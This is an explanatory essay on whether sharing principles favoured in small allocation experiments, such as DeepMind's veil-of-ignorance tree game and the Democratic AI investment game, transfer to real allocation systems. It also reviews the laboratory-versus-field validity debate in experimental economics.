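# From small allocation games to real systems with many stakeholders: why a sharing principle may not carry over

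## What allocation games are and what it means to carry a result beyond them

An allocation game is an experiment in which a few participants divide a resource, or are subject to a rule that divides it, for real or nominal payoffs. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have used such games for decades to learn which sharing rules people pick and how groups fare under them. Most of the rules express a distributive principle, a general statement of who should get how much, such as "help the worst-off first". Some principles do well in these games, which looks like a reason for welfare agencies, transplant services, universities and the builders of AI systems to use them when dividing things among many people. How strong a reason it is depends on a chain of assumptions that connects the game to the larger system.

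The running example is a game from *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023). Each participant is one of four players who harvest trees in separate fields. Some fields are dense and easy to harvest, while others are sparse. An AI assistant can add to any player's harvest, and the participant chooses the principle it will follow. It can either "Collect as many trees as possible", which in practice means helping in the dense fields, or collect for the players who start out most disadvantaged. Participants who chose without knowing which field they would get, behind what philosophers call a veil of ignorance, picked the second principle more often than those who knew.

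The assistant in this game is the allocator, the person or thing that applies the sharing rule. An agency or a single official can fill the same role. The four players are the stakeholders, the people whose interests the allocation affects. Outside a game, the stakeholders include people who take no part, such as the family of someone on a housing list. The target system is the real allocation system to which someone wants to apply the result. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) names several candidates in which algorithms already help decide who gets what: welfare support, public housing, loans, mortgages and insurance.

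### Six ways to divide twenty hours of help

Suppose players A, B, C and D harvest 80, 60, 40 and 20 trees on their own. The helper has 20 hours to spend, in whole hours, and each hour of its work adds 4 trees in A's field, 3 in B's, 2 in C's and 1 in D's.

| Principle | Hours of help to A, B, C, D | Final harvest of A, B, C, D | Group total | Smallest harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximisation | 20, 0, 0, 0 | 160, 60, 40, 20 | 280 | 20 |
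| Worst-off-first | 0, 0, 0, 20 | 80, 60, 40, 40 | 220 | 40 |
| Weighted priority | 0, 0, 5, 15 | 80, 60, 50, 35 | 225 | 35 |
| Equal shares of help | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 100, 75, 50, 25 | 250 | 25 |
| Shares proportional to contribution | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 112, 78, 48, 22 | 260 | 22 |
| Floor of 30 trees, then maximisation | 10, 0, 0, 10 | 120, 60, 40, 30 | 250 | 30 |

Maximisation makes the group's total as large as possible, whoever receives it, so every hour goes to A. Worst-off-first, also called maximin, makes the smallest share as large as possible. Every hour therefore goes to D, although an hour in D's field adds only a quarter of what it would add in A's.

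Weighted priority lies between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the exact form: choose the outcome with the largest sum g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ), where each w is one person's well-being and g is a function that always rises, but more and more slowly. Gains to worse-off people therefore count for more, though never infinitely more. The table treats trees as well-being and takes g(w) = −1/w, which makes an extra tree for someone with 20 trees count about sixteen times as much as one for someone with 80. Weighted priority differs from worst-off-first over the last five hours of help, which can bring D five more trees or C ten more. Worst-off-first gives the hours to D, because C's larger gain has no weight as long as D can still rise, while weighted priority gives them to C. This result depends on the choice of g. With the logarithm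 in place of −1/w, the best division is five hours each, the same as equal shares.

Weidinger and colleagues call their second principle "prioritarian" but describe it as maximising the minimum outcome, which puts the worst-off first. Philosophers mostly use the word for weighted priority.

Even equal shares, which looks like the simplest of the six principles, requires a decision about what to equalise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* treats strict equality as a group of related principles that differ over what to measure and when. The table equalises hours of help. Harvests could be made equal only if the helper spent all its time on D and somebody then destroyed 60 of A's and B's trees. That destruction would increase equality but benefit no one, which is the basis of the philosopher Derek Parfit's "levelling down objection" to valuing equality for its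 own sake.

Shares proportional to contribution raise a similar question about what should count as contribution. The table counts trees harvested. If people deserve hours for their effort instead, and all four players work equally hard, each deserves the same number. The usual objection to rewarding output, which goes back to John Rawls, is that people's productivity depends heavily on things they do not control. In the tree game, a random draw decides who gets the dense field.

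The principle in the last row guarantees everyone a floor, here 30 trees, and uses the remaining help to maximise the total. The level of the floor has to be chosen separately. A floor of 20 trees would have no effect, while a floor of 40 would use up all the help and give the same allocation as worst-off-first.

### Internal and external validity

Campbell and Stanley's *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* supplies the standard terms for discussing how far a result applies. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in this experiment. External validity concerns the populations, settings, treatments and measurements to which the effect extends. Campbell and Stanley thought internal validity was indispensable and that no one could ever completely answer the question of external validity. They also saw that increasing one often reduces the other.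 The tree game, for example, has only four fields and two principles, which makes the veil's effect on people's choices easy to see but also makes the game unlike a housing office.

*External Validity* (Findley, Kikuta and Denly, 2021) treats validity as a property of an inference, not of a study or theory, so an inference from a game to another setting can be valid but the game itself cannot. Generalisability concerns inferences from a sample to the population it came from, such as from British online volunteers to British adults. Transportability concerns inferences to a different population, which are usually harder. Taking a sharing principle from a game to a welfare programme is mostly a matter of transportability, but more than the people changes. *Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) separates populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. In the tree game, the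 treatment is one sentence of instruction and the outcome is a count of trees. A welfare programme has a body of eligibility rules, and its outcomes include rent paid and children fed.

### Three meanings of "validated"

The claim that a game has validated a principle can mean that people chose the principle, that they preferred living under it, or that it produced good outcomes.

The tree game tests which rule players choose, while a game from DeepMind (2022) tests which rule they prefer after experiencing two of them. Four players with unequal funds decided how much to put into a common pool. They played under two different referees, who shared out the proceeds, and then voted for the one they wanted for a further game. The experimenter can also measure whether a rule produces good outcomes, regardless of what the players think of it.

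These can conflict. People may choose a rule because its description sounds fair but dislike it once they have lived with it, or vote for a rule that leaves the group poorer. Appealing to good outcomes also requires a standard of goodness, and the choice of standard largely determines which principle is favoured. In the table, maximisation gives the higher group total (280 against 220), but the smallest harvest is larger under worst-off-first (40 against 20).

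None of the three shows that a principle is just. This is an old point about facts and norms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies to economics: a science of causes and effects can guide people who already hold a moral principle, but it cannot supply the principle. Weidinger and colleagues likewise say their results can inform the normative debate but not settle it. Popular opinion is still relevant to that debate. Several philosophers argue that a theory of justice should take the public's beliefs seriously, though not uncritically, and a few go further, holding that the outcome of a legitimate democratic process partly constitutes what is just. Even on that view, an anonymous choice between two options in an online study is very different from a democratic decision.

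### The inference, premise by premise

Gabriel and McKee (2023) say in *How can we build human values into AI?* that the effects of each principle were relatively clear in the tree game, but will not always be. The full argument from a game to a target system is as follows.

1. The principle did well in the game, in a stated sense: people chose it, preferred living under it, or had better outcomes under it.
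2. People outside the game act and judge as they did in it.
3. The principle keeps its content and its appeal in larger groups.
4. The allocator knows each person's position.
5. The rule does not shrink what there is to share.
6. The allocator knows who the claimants are, and they fall into clear groups.
7. Benefit has one agreed measure.
8. The rule leaves the population as it was.

Therefore the principle will do as well in the target system.

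"As well" has to mean the same thing throughout the argument as it does in premise 1. An argument that starts from what people chose and concludes that outcomes will be good uses the phrase in two different senses.

In the tree game the density of each field is visible, while a housing office depends heavily on what applicants report. Premise 4 is therefore safest under a strategyproof rule, under which nobody can gain by reporting something false. On premise 7, real allocators seldom observe benefit directly, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they care about, such as assets for poverty. Premise 8 fails where there is feedback, meaning that the rule changes how people behave, which in turn changes the data used to apply or revise the rule. Gabriel cites the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's example of a credit score that makes a borrower more likely to default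 by raising the price of the loan.

How much each premise matters depends on the application. A claim only that people elsewhere would choose the principle depends mainly on premises 2 and 3, while a claim about outcomes depends on all of them. Some systems also satisfy a premise easily. For example, premise 5 is little problem for a university allocating this term's seats, because the number of seats does not shrink depending on who gets them.

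Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, argue that a general causal claim follows from an experiment only if the researcher states every assumption it needs, including those about where the claim holds. In their fictional example, a laboratory randomly assigns reminder postcards to people called for jury service in Riverside County, California. Cards that threaten fines or imprisonment raise turnout by 10%, and the laboratory concludes that enforcement messages cause jurors to turn up. It then repeats the trial in richer Orange County next door and finds no effect. The Riverside result still stands, but the laboratory's general conclusion loses its support because it left out the conditions it depended on.

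The same holds for sharing principles. If the allocator in a welfare programme cannot tell who is worst off, the tree game is no longer a reason to use worst-off-first there. Worst-off-first may still be the right principle for that programme because of, say, a moral argument or a trial in the programme itself. Even a bad result in the target system would not refute it outright. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of distributive justice, immoral results in practice count decisively against a principle only if some alternative would do better overall. But according to the same account, a principle that nobody can put into practice, because they lack the information or administrative means, is not yet a serious candidate.

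One objection to arguing from games in this way at all comes from *Against external validity* (Reiss, 2018), which holds that the habit of establishing a claim in a model system first, and then asking how far it extends, encourages poor reasoning. Researchers usually turn to a model because the target is hard to study directly, and that normally means the two differ in ways that matter. Reiss would instead begin with a hypothesis about the target and ask what evidence it needs. The list above partly answers this objection, since premises 2 to 8 are all claims about the target system that more laboratory play cannot establish on its own. But anyone who knew all seven to be true of a particular housing office would already know a great deal about how the principle would work there, and would have less use for the game.

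## What the games found and what they held fixed

Premise 1, that the principle did well in the game, is the only step of the argument that researchers can check in the laboratory. Three sets of experiments each produced a different clear favourite. In the tree game, the favourite was worst-off-first. Groups of students preferred a guaranteed minimum income with maximisation above it. In an investment game, players voted for a rule that rewards people according to the fraction of their money they put in.

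### Choosing before knowing one's place

Weidinger and colleagues ran the tree game in five versions. They recruited 2,508 UK residents through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and analysed the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Participants who knew their field before choosing served as the control group. Everyone expected a bonus that grew with the number of trees in their own field. Most versions described the harvest with the help of bar charts and took 11 or 12 minutes. In the live version, participants steered a figure around a field for a minute while the AI assistant moved between fields.

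| Version | Recruited | Analysed | Odds ratio for choosing worst-off-first, veil against control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 239 | 209 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| Larger repeat of the basic version | 890 | 776 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| Live game | 891 | 707 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| Participants know the other players are bots | 253 | 213 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 235 | 196 | No clear effect (p = .21) |

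The odds of a choice are the probability that someone makes it divided by the probability that they do not. If half of the control group chose worst-off-first, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% of those behind the veil did. The odds ratio of 9.3 comes from a small sample and has a very wide interval. The two large versions, whose plans the researchers registered in advance, are a better guide to the size of the effect, and the ratio is below 3 in both.

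In all five versions, each participant played with three computer bots, although in four of them the researchers told participants that the bots were people. When participants knew about the bots, the veil still made them more likely to choose worst-off-first, which surprised the researchers. This result is strange if the choice expresses concern for the other players, since there was nobody else to help.

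One older explanation for such choices is that people behind a veil are insuring themselves against a bad draw. Weidinger and colleagues tested this by asking participants about their attitude to risk and counting how often they mentioned fairness when explaining their choice. In the basic version, mentions of fairness accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, attitudes to risk for 6.5%, and political orientation for even less. This is evidence against the insurance explanation, but participants wrote down their reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying a decision made for other reasons.

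The effect also seemed to depend on how the principles were described. In the last version, the researchers replaced the descriptions with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" but kept the bar charts, so participants could still see who would get what. The veil then had no statistically clear effect on their choices. This suggests that people were responding partly to the phrase "most disadvantaged" and not only to the allocation itself, though with only 196 participants the study could have missed a moderate effect. Gabriel and McKee wrote in their summary of the research that the preference for worst-off-first appeared in all five versions, without mentioning this exception.

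### When a guaranteed floor is on the list

In the tree game, anyone who disliked sending all the help to the dense fields had just one alternative. An older series of experiments, described in *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992), offered more options. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and their colleagues asked groups of five university students in Canada, the United States and Poland to agree on a principle for distributing income. The students could choose to maximise the lowest income, the average income, the average with a guaranteed minimum income, or the average with a limit on the gap between richest and poorest. They could also propose other principles.

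Before the group discussion, the students practised on examples. The following table shows one of them. The averages use the class sizes that *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) reports for these experiments: 5, 10, 50, 25 and 10% of people, from the highest income class to the lowest.

| Distribution | Lowest income | Average income | Principle that selects it |
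|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $20,750 | Maximise the average |
| 2 | $13,000 | $19,150 | Maximise the average with a gap of at most $15,000 |
| 3 | $14,000 | $19,850 | Maximise the average with a floor of $14,000 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $18,050 | Maximise the lowest income |

Moving from distribution 1 to distribution 3 raises the lowest income by $2,000 and lowers the average income by $900. Moving on to distribution 4 raises the lowest income by another $1,000 and lowers the average by another $1,800. A group that sets a floor can stop at distribution 3 if it thinks the lowest income there is high enough.

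When the students made the binding decision, they did not know which distributions were available or which income class they would draw. They had to agree unanimously by secret ballot, and if they failed, the experimenters picked a distribution at random. Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, 78% chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing a floor. Ten chose to maximise the average without a floor, and only one chose to maximise the lowest income. In their discussions, many students wanted to protect people from destitution while preserving the incentive to work and the chance of a high income. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) had already reported the same preference in the earliest of these groups.

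The researchers varied the experiment to see whether the result would change. Some groups practised with much worse minimum incomes, some divided losses from a $40 credit instead of gains, and some read instructions that never mentioned justice. Still, only that one group chose worst-off-first. Groups reached agreement less reliably. Seven failed to agree, all of them in Poland, where the experimenters called a vote after five minutes and ended the session at the first deadlock. Groups elsewhere could keep talking, and took about 25 minutes on average.

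The groups that agreed on a floor set it at different levels. The average was between about $10,300 and $11,300 at the three North American universities, but about $19,700 in Warsaw. These experiments therefore don't provide an agreed amount for a welfare agency that adopts the principle.

The students' preference and the result of the tree game are compatible. Someone whose first choice is a floor may well pick worst-off-first when the only other option sends all the help to people who are already doing well. The number of options may not fully explain the difference, though, because the students decided about incomes in groups, after discussion, while the tree-game participants decided alone about an assistant's time. Offering a floor in the tree game would test this more directly. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing such mixed principles, along with giving everyone equal benefits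 and spending equal time on everyone.

More recently, Deck and colleagues repeated the student experiment with groups of AI agents built on large language models. In their main comparison, 29 of 33 AI groups chose a floor with maximisation, against 23 of 34 human groups. But the choice varied with the model and the language. When the agents ran on Chinese models, 14 of 33 groups chose to maximise the lowest income, compared with 4 of 33 on American models. With Spanish-speaking agents, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree, compared with 4 of 34 in English. AI agents playing for symbolic payoffs are weak evidence about what people would choose, but the results show that groups' choices in this game can shift considerably with different participants, even under the same rules.

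### Standing by a choice when it no longer pays

To test whether people would stand by a principle when it worked against them, Weidinger and colleagues gave each participant a new random field after the harvest and asked which principle they would choose for another round. The most informative answers come from people whose original choice had helped them but would not help them in the new field.

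In the larger repeat of the basic version, 66% of those who had chosen worst-off-first behind the veil kept that choice when they moved from a sparse field to a dense one, compared with 30% in the control group. Among those who had chosen maximisation, only 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group kept it when they moved from a dense field to a sparse one. Across all such cases, the odds of repeating one's choice were 3.8 times as high in the veil group. The live game gave a similar ratio of 3.3, but there was no clear difference between the groups when participants knew about the bots or saw only the labels "A" and "B".

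The 66% calls for caution for two reasons. The extra round was hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by standing by a principle. The two groups also contained different mixes of people. Control participants in sparse fields had a selfish reason to choose worst-off-first, and those who chose it for that reason would naturally drop it after moving to a dense field. Nobody behind the veil knew whether the principle would benefit them. Some of the gap may therefore come from who chose the principle rather than from commitment created by the veil.

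In the live game, the researchers left 421 of the 707 participants out of this analysis because their harvests did not match the rank of their fields. A skilful player in a sparse field could harvest more than someone in a denser one, and a slow player in a dense field could finish last and still get no help under worst-off-first. The assistant could not correct for this because it followed one of four preset paths for each principle, which took it mainly to the two sparser fields under worst-off-first and to the two denser fields under maximisation. Those paths could reflect players' positions only because the experimenters had fixed the fields in advance. Once participants could affect their own harvests, the starting position was no longer a reliable guide to who was worst off, even in a one-minute game with four players.

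### Voting after playing under a rule

The DeepMind investment game comes closer to testing whether people like living under a rule. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) gave 10 coins to one player in each group of four at the start of every round. The other three each got the same amount, from 2 coins in the most unequal groups to 10 in the equal ones. Contributions to the common fund grew by a factor of 1.6, and players had to work out from experience how the referee divided the fund.

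The researchers began with three hand-made rules. In the table, cᵢ is player i's contribution, C is the group's total contribution, ρᵢ is the fraction of player i's endowment that they contributed, and P is the sum of those fractions. The last two columns show what players in a (10, 2, 2, 2) group hold at the end of a round, including any coins they kept.

| Rule | Payout to player i | Everyone contributes everything: rich player, each poorer player | Rich player contributes nothing, others everything: rich player, each poorer player |
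|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 1.6 × C / 4 | 6.4, 6.4 | 12.4, 2.4 |
| Libertarian | 1.6 × cᵢ | 16, 3.2 | 10, 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1.6 × C × ρᵢ / P | 6.4, 6.4 | 10, 3.2 |

The group does best when everyone contributes everything. Under the strict egalitarian rule, however, each coin returns only 0.4 coins to the person who gave it, so everyone gains by keeping their coins. The libertarian rule removes that temptation by returning 1.6 coins per coin contributed, but it preserves the initial inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule treats a poor player who gives 2 coins out of 2 the same as a rich player who gives 10 out of 10, which makes contributing very attractive to the poorer players but costly to the rich one.

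Koster and colleagues measured how 756 people responded to different sharing rules. The rich player's contributions fell over ten rounds under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players quickly learned to contribute, but the rich player's contributions in unequal groups stayed flat and were lower when the others had less.

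The researchers then used AI to search for a rule that players would like better. They trained neural networks to imitate how earlier players had contributed, and simulated votes based on how much each player received relative to their endowment. They then used reinforcement learning to train another network to divide the fund. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many actions and adjusts towards those that earn more reward, which here was votes from the simulated players. The resulting rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, since it pays people largely according to the fraction of their endowment they contribute, but it returns almost nothing to anyone who gives less than about half.

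New groups of people played ten rounds under this learned rule and ten under a hand-made one, in varying order, and then voted between the two. The chance that a group would play under a rule again was proportional to the votes it got, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference. The learned rule won 66.2% of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule.

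The narrowest of these wins depended on how unequal the groups were. Against the liberal egalitarian rule, the learned rule won 64.5% of the votes when all four players had equal endowments and 54.5% under moderate inequality. In the most unequal groups its share was 47.4%, which is not reliably different from a tie. The overall figure of 54.5% therefore averages over a mix of groups that the researchers chose. People in a target system with much greater inequality, or a different pattern of it, might not prefer the same rule.

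Koster and colleagues also found a rule that failed to carry over to new participants. They trained this second rule in the same way, but with simulated players who learned to maximise their own returns instead of imitating people. In unequal groups, it paid most of the fund to the three poorer players and little to the rich one. With real people, the rich player soon stopped contributing, and everyone lost out, including the poorer players. Overall, 57.2% of 736 participants preferred the rule trained on imitations of people. When endowments were equal, the two rules behaved almost identically and participants did not clearly prefer either.

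This failure bears on premise 2. Both rules were trained with the same game, payoffs and method, and only the assumption about how people behave differed. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that results from simulated people are only as good as the model behind them and its fit to the data. The imitation-based rule succeeded with people from the same kind of online platforms that had supplied its training data. Going from those platforms to a country's taxpayers would be a much larger step.

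In a final experiment, the researchers compared the learned rule with human referees. These were 61 former players who trained for about an hour and were paid £2 for each vote they won. New players gave the learned rule 62.4% of their votes. The human referees responded less to differences in contribution and gave poorer players too little credit for contributing a large share of what they had. The comparison used only one set of endowments, (10, 4, 4, 4), and the players did not know which referee was human.

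A rule could be popular with these voters without being fair to all of them. In every unequal group the three poorer players outnumbered the rich one, so a majority vote tended to protect the disadvantaged. Koster and colleagues note that this matches the distribution of wealth in most societies, but warn that the method could favour a majority over a minority elsewhere. The worst-off people in a real system may well be a minority, as patients with a rare condition are in a health service. The researchers leave open whether players would have voted differently if someone had explained the rules in words. They might have, since the effect of the veil faded in the tree game without a verbal description.

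### What the experimenters held fixed

These researchers were cautious about real-world use. Koster and colleagues describe their method as a way of designing policies for elected representatives to consider, "not a recipe for deploying AI in the public sphere". Weidinger and colleagues, quoted in PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), said they had asked about AI "under very specific circumstances" and hoped the study would be repeated with other applications and in other cultures. In Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), Weidinger and Gabriel called the tree game a proof of concept and said that choosing principles for AI requires democratically legitimate processes. They still concluded that prioritising the worst-off is a good starting point for building just systems. That conclusion depends on the other premises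 as well as premise 1.

The table below shows how each game dealt with those premises. In most cases the experimenters made the premise true by design. The main exception is premise 5 in the investment game, where players could and did shrink the fund. Even there, a rule had no lasting effect on anyone's means. Each player's endowment stayed the same in all 34 rounds regardless of earlier earnings, so a poor player whom the rule treated generously began the next round just as poor.

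| Premise | Tree game | Investment game | Student income experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. People act and judge the same way outside | UK online participants; 11 to 21 minutes; harvest bonus of up to £1.50 | UK and US online participants; 20 to 30 minutes; total pay of up to £8 | Students at four universities; one session; small cash payments |
| 3. Larger groups make no difference | One person and three bots | Four people | Five people |
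| 4. The allocator knows each person's position | Experimenters assigned the fields | Referee saw every endowment and contribution exactly | Experimenters assigned income classes by random draw |
| 5. The rule does not shrink what there is to share | Assistant's help did not depend on anyone's effort | Not fixed: players chose how much to contribute | Experimenters supplied the incomes, except in a separate set of experiments where students earned them |
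| 6. The claimants are known and fall into clear groups | Four fields; no entry or exit | One player with 10 coins and three with equal endowments; researchers discarded games with missing data | Five students and five income classes; no entry or exit |
| 7. Benefit has one agreed measure | Trees, which counted towards a cash bonus | Coins, which converted into cash | Dollars of income, which converted into cash |
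| 8. The rule leaves the population as it was | One harvest, then a hypothetical choice | Same endowments in every round | One group decision, then payment |

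## Whether people act outside a game as they do in it

Premise 2 covers both how people act and which rules they judge to be fair. A housing office that adopts worst-off-first needs the public to accept the rule, but it doesn't need applicants to be generous to one another, because the office does the sharing. A scheme that depends on voluntary contributions, like the investment game, also needs people to behave as they did in the laboratory. Most of the debate has been about behaviour, and much of the evidence comes from the dictator game. In this game, one participant receives money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say.

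### Why people may be more generous in a laboratory

Games of this kind are supposed to measure social preferences, meaning how much people care about what others get. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, argued that they are a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. They describe a person's choice with a simple equation:

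U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

Here a is the action, v the stakes, n the strength of any social norm against the action, and s the scrutiny, or how closely others are watching. W is the value of the money and M is the moral cost or benefit. Scrutiny appears only in M, so people will give up more money to do the right thing when someone is watching, even though their values haven't changed. Higher stakes affect both terms, but Levitt and List expect money to matter relatively more as the stakes rise.

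The main example comes from List's experiments with sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more, although nothing obliged them to. List then sent buyers to dealers at a card show without telling the dealers about the experiment. There, dealers provided high quality only when their reputation depended on it. When they thought a buyer could not get the card graded and was unlikely to come back, the card's quality had little relationship to the price.

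Other experiments changed one feature of the dictator game at a time. Hoffman and colleagues found that 22 of 48 people gave away at least $3 of their $10 under the usual conditions, but only 12 of 77 did so when the experimenter could not tell who had given what. Levitt and List acknowledge that other data cast doubt on this result. In one experiment, raising the stakes from $10 to $100 cut the median gift from 40% to 20% of the money, but in another, gifts did not differ noticeably between $10 and $40.

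How much people give also depends on the options they have. In the standard game, the least generous option is to give nothing. When participants could also take up to $10 from the other person, they gave little. Some people will pay to avoid playing. The tree game also restricted participants' choices, offering only two options.

Volunteers may also differ from everyone else. Dealers who refused List's invitation to the laboratory were less generous at the card show than those who accepted, though the difference was not statistically significant. The bias can also go the other way, since chief executives in Costa Rica were more trusting in a game than students were.

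Participants also bring their own context, which experimenters cannot remove. When researchers ran almost identical games in 15 small-scale societies, behaviour varied greatly. The Orma of Kenya likened the contribution game to *harambee*, their custom of collecting money from households for a school or road, and gave generously.

Levitt and List don't think laboratories always exaggerate generosity. People may be kinder to family and friends than to anonymous strangers. They may also face more scrutiny outside the laboratory, as a village committee might when it shares out aid among its neighbours, though someone filling in a tax return faces less.

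### Direction and size

Falk and Heckman (2009), in *Lab Experiments Are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences*, reject the idea that field data are better because they are more realistic. Laboratory control lets researchers separate causes that usually occur together. If well-paid workers try harder, for example, they may be returning a favour or protecting their reputation, or they may simply be better workers. An experimenter can rule out the last two explanations.

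Falk and Heckman write an outcome as Y = f(X₁, X*), where X₁ is the cause being studied and X* is everything else that affects the outcome. X* differs between students in a laboratory and dealers at a card show. We can't necessarily use results from either to predict what will happen in a third setting, such as a housing office, unless we have a model of how the differences affect the outcome. A given change in X₁ has the same effect everywhere only if the contribution of X₁ to Y is linear and does not depend on X*.

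Predicting the direction of an effect requires weaker assumptions than predicting its size. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, point out that the outcome Y only has to move consistently in one direction as the variable X₁ increases, and the differences between laboratory and field must not reverse that direction. They argue that most experimenters never meant to claim more than this. They also quote Levitt and List accepting that the direction of laboratory findings is likely to carry over even when the size is not, so the two sides disagree less than they first appear to.

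The distinction between the direction of an effect and its size is of limited help with sharing rules. Hiding people's positions may make them more likely to choose worst-off-first, but whether most people would choose it depends on the size of the effect, because support has to exceed half. If hiding positions raised support from 50% to 72% in a game but from 20% to 30% in a housing programme, the direction would be the same, but most people in the programme would still oppose the rule. The learned rule in the investment game lost its clear majority in this way when the researchers made endowments more unequal.

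The ranking of two rules can also reverse. Kessler and Vesterlund describe research on all-pay charity auctions, in which every bidder pays their bid whether or not they win. In theory and in the laboratory, these auctions raised more money than other ways of fundraising. In field experiments they raised less, because potential donors could stay away, whereas the earlier work had assumed that everyone would take part. Similarly, whether an auction with a falling price earns more than one with sealed bids depends on how fast the price falls. Kessler and Vesterlund reasonably blame these failures on the experimenters' models, not on laboratories in general. But an agency that wants to use a sharing rule still may not know which important feature the game left out.

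The economist Colin Camerer replied to Levitt and List that an experiment designed to find general principles does not have to predict behaviour in any particular place. Kessler and Vesterlund report, however, that he agrees external validity is crucial when the aim is to inform policy, as it is for anyone applying a sharing principle to a real system. Camerer also compared six closely matched pairs of laboratory and field studies and found that their results generally agreed, although the standard for agreement differed from pair to pair.

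Coppock and Green (2015) compared laboratory and field results more systematically in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*. They started with about 80 papers and kept 12 pairs of studies that estimated the effect of a similar treatment in both settings. Larger effects in the laboratory tended to go with larger effects in the field, with a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. This is encouraging, but researchers choose which pairs to run and which to publish, and that selection could inflate the correlation. In an example Coppock and Green constructed with invented data, leaving out two of eight pairs raises it from 0.14 to 0.76. The 12 real pairs also covered subjects such as bribery, political advertising and fundraising, and none tested a distributive principle.

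*On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, Al-Ubaydli and List's response to Camerer, held that strong conclusions would have to wait for more field experiments linking laboratories to the settings of interest. *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) defends laboratories against economists who would abandon them, arguing that laboratory and field experiments measure different quantities and that researchers need both. It also cites Holzmeister and colleagues' analysis of 86 studies, which found that results varied more with the design of the experiment and the method of analysis than with the population. If that holds for allocation games, repeating the tree game in ten more countries with the same instructions would be a weaker test than changing the instructions.

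### The same people in games and outside them

Coppock and Green left out studies that measure how generous people are without testing a treatment. In such studies, games have been worst at predicting what people do outside the game. For example, Levitt and List describe an experiment by Benz and Meier in which people who had never given to certain charities gave them 60% of their money in the laboratory.

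In *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019) compared people's choices in several games with their behaviour in field situations and their own reports of past behaviour. Choices in the games explained both poorly. They also reviewed earlier research. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, report that only 39.7% of the correlations in that review between games and field behaviour were statistically significant, and that the average correlation was 0.14. A correlation of 0.14 means that differences in how people play account for about 2% of the variation in how they behave outside the game.

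Wang and Navarro-Martinez then tried to improve the prediction by making the dictator game more like the situation they wanted to predict. They recruited 440 people, mostly current and former students, for three experiments. A few days after playing, participants returned for unrelated tasks, received €15 in cash and walked out through a campus square, where someone collecting for charity asked them for a donation. Participants did not know the request was part of the study. About half gave nothing. Each game in the table keeps the changes made in the games above it.

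| Game | What changed | Average gift from about €5 | Correlation with donation in the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard game, giving to another participant | €1.38 | 0.21 |
| 2 | A charity receives the gift | €2.24 | About 0.18 |
| 3 | Participants earn the money by typing | €1.34 | About 0.58 |
| 4 | A collector asks for the gift in person | €1.21 | 0.65 |

Using a charity made people more generous but did not improve the prediction. Those who later gave nothing in the square had given an average of €1.96 in Game 2. The prediction improved greatly when participants had to give away money they had earned. This matters for allocation games because most of them have participants divide money or help that the experimenter has just given them.

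A correlation of 0.65 is very high for two separate acts, but Game 4 closely resembled the encounter in the square. The changes to the game did not help predict whether participants followed up an email about volunteering a few weeks later, which is a different kind of generosity. A game can therefore predict behaviour in one setting quite well if it copies the right features of that setting, without being a good measure of generosity in general.

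Some of the weak correlations may be due to measurement error. A single choice in a game is a noisy measure of someone's character, and so is a single encounter with a charity collector. The standard formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the game × reliability of the field measure)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that comes from stable differences between people. If the true correlation between behaviour in a game and behaviour outside it is 0.5, and both measures have a reliability of 0.3, researchers will observe a correlation of only 0.15. To reduce measurement error, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, followed people's daily helpful behaviour for 14 days and had them play three games on seven occasions. The games predicted behaviour much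 better when the researchers combined more rounds of the games and more helpful acts.

Random error cannot be the whole explanation, however. It makes generous people harder to tell from selfish ones, but it doesn't explain why people who never give to a charity would hand over more than half their money in a laboratory. Predicting how much a population will contribute to a real scheme requires an accurate average, and repeating the same game won't correct an inaccurate one.

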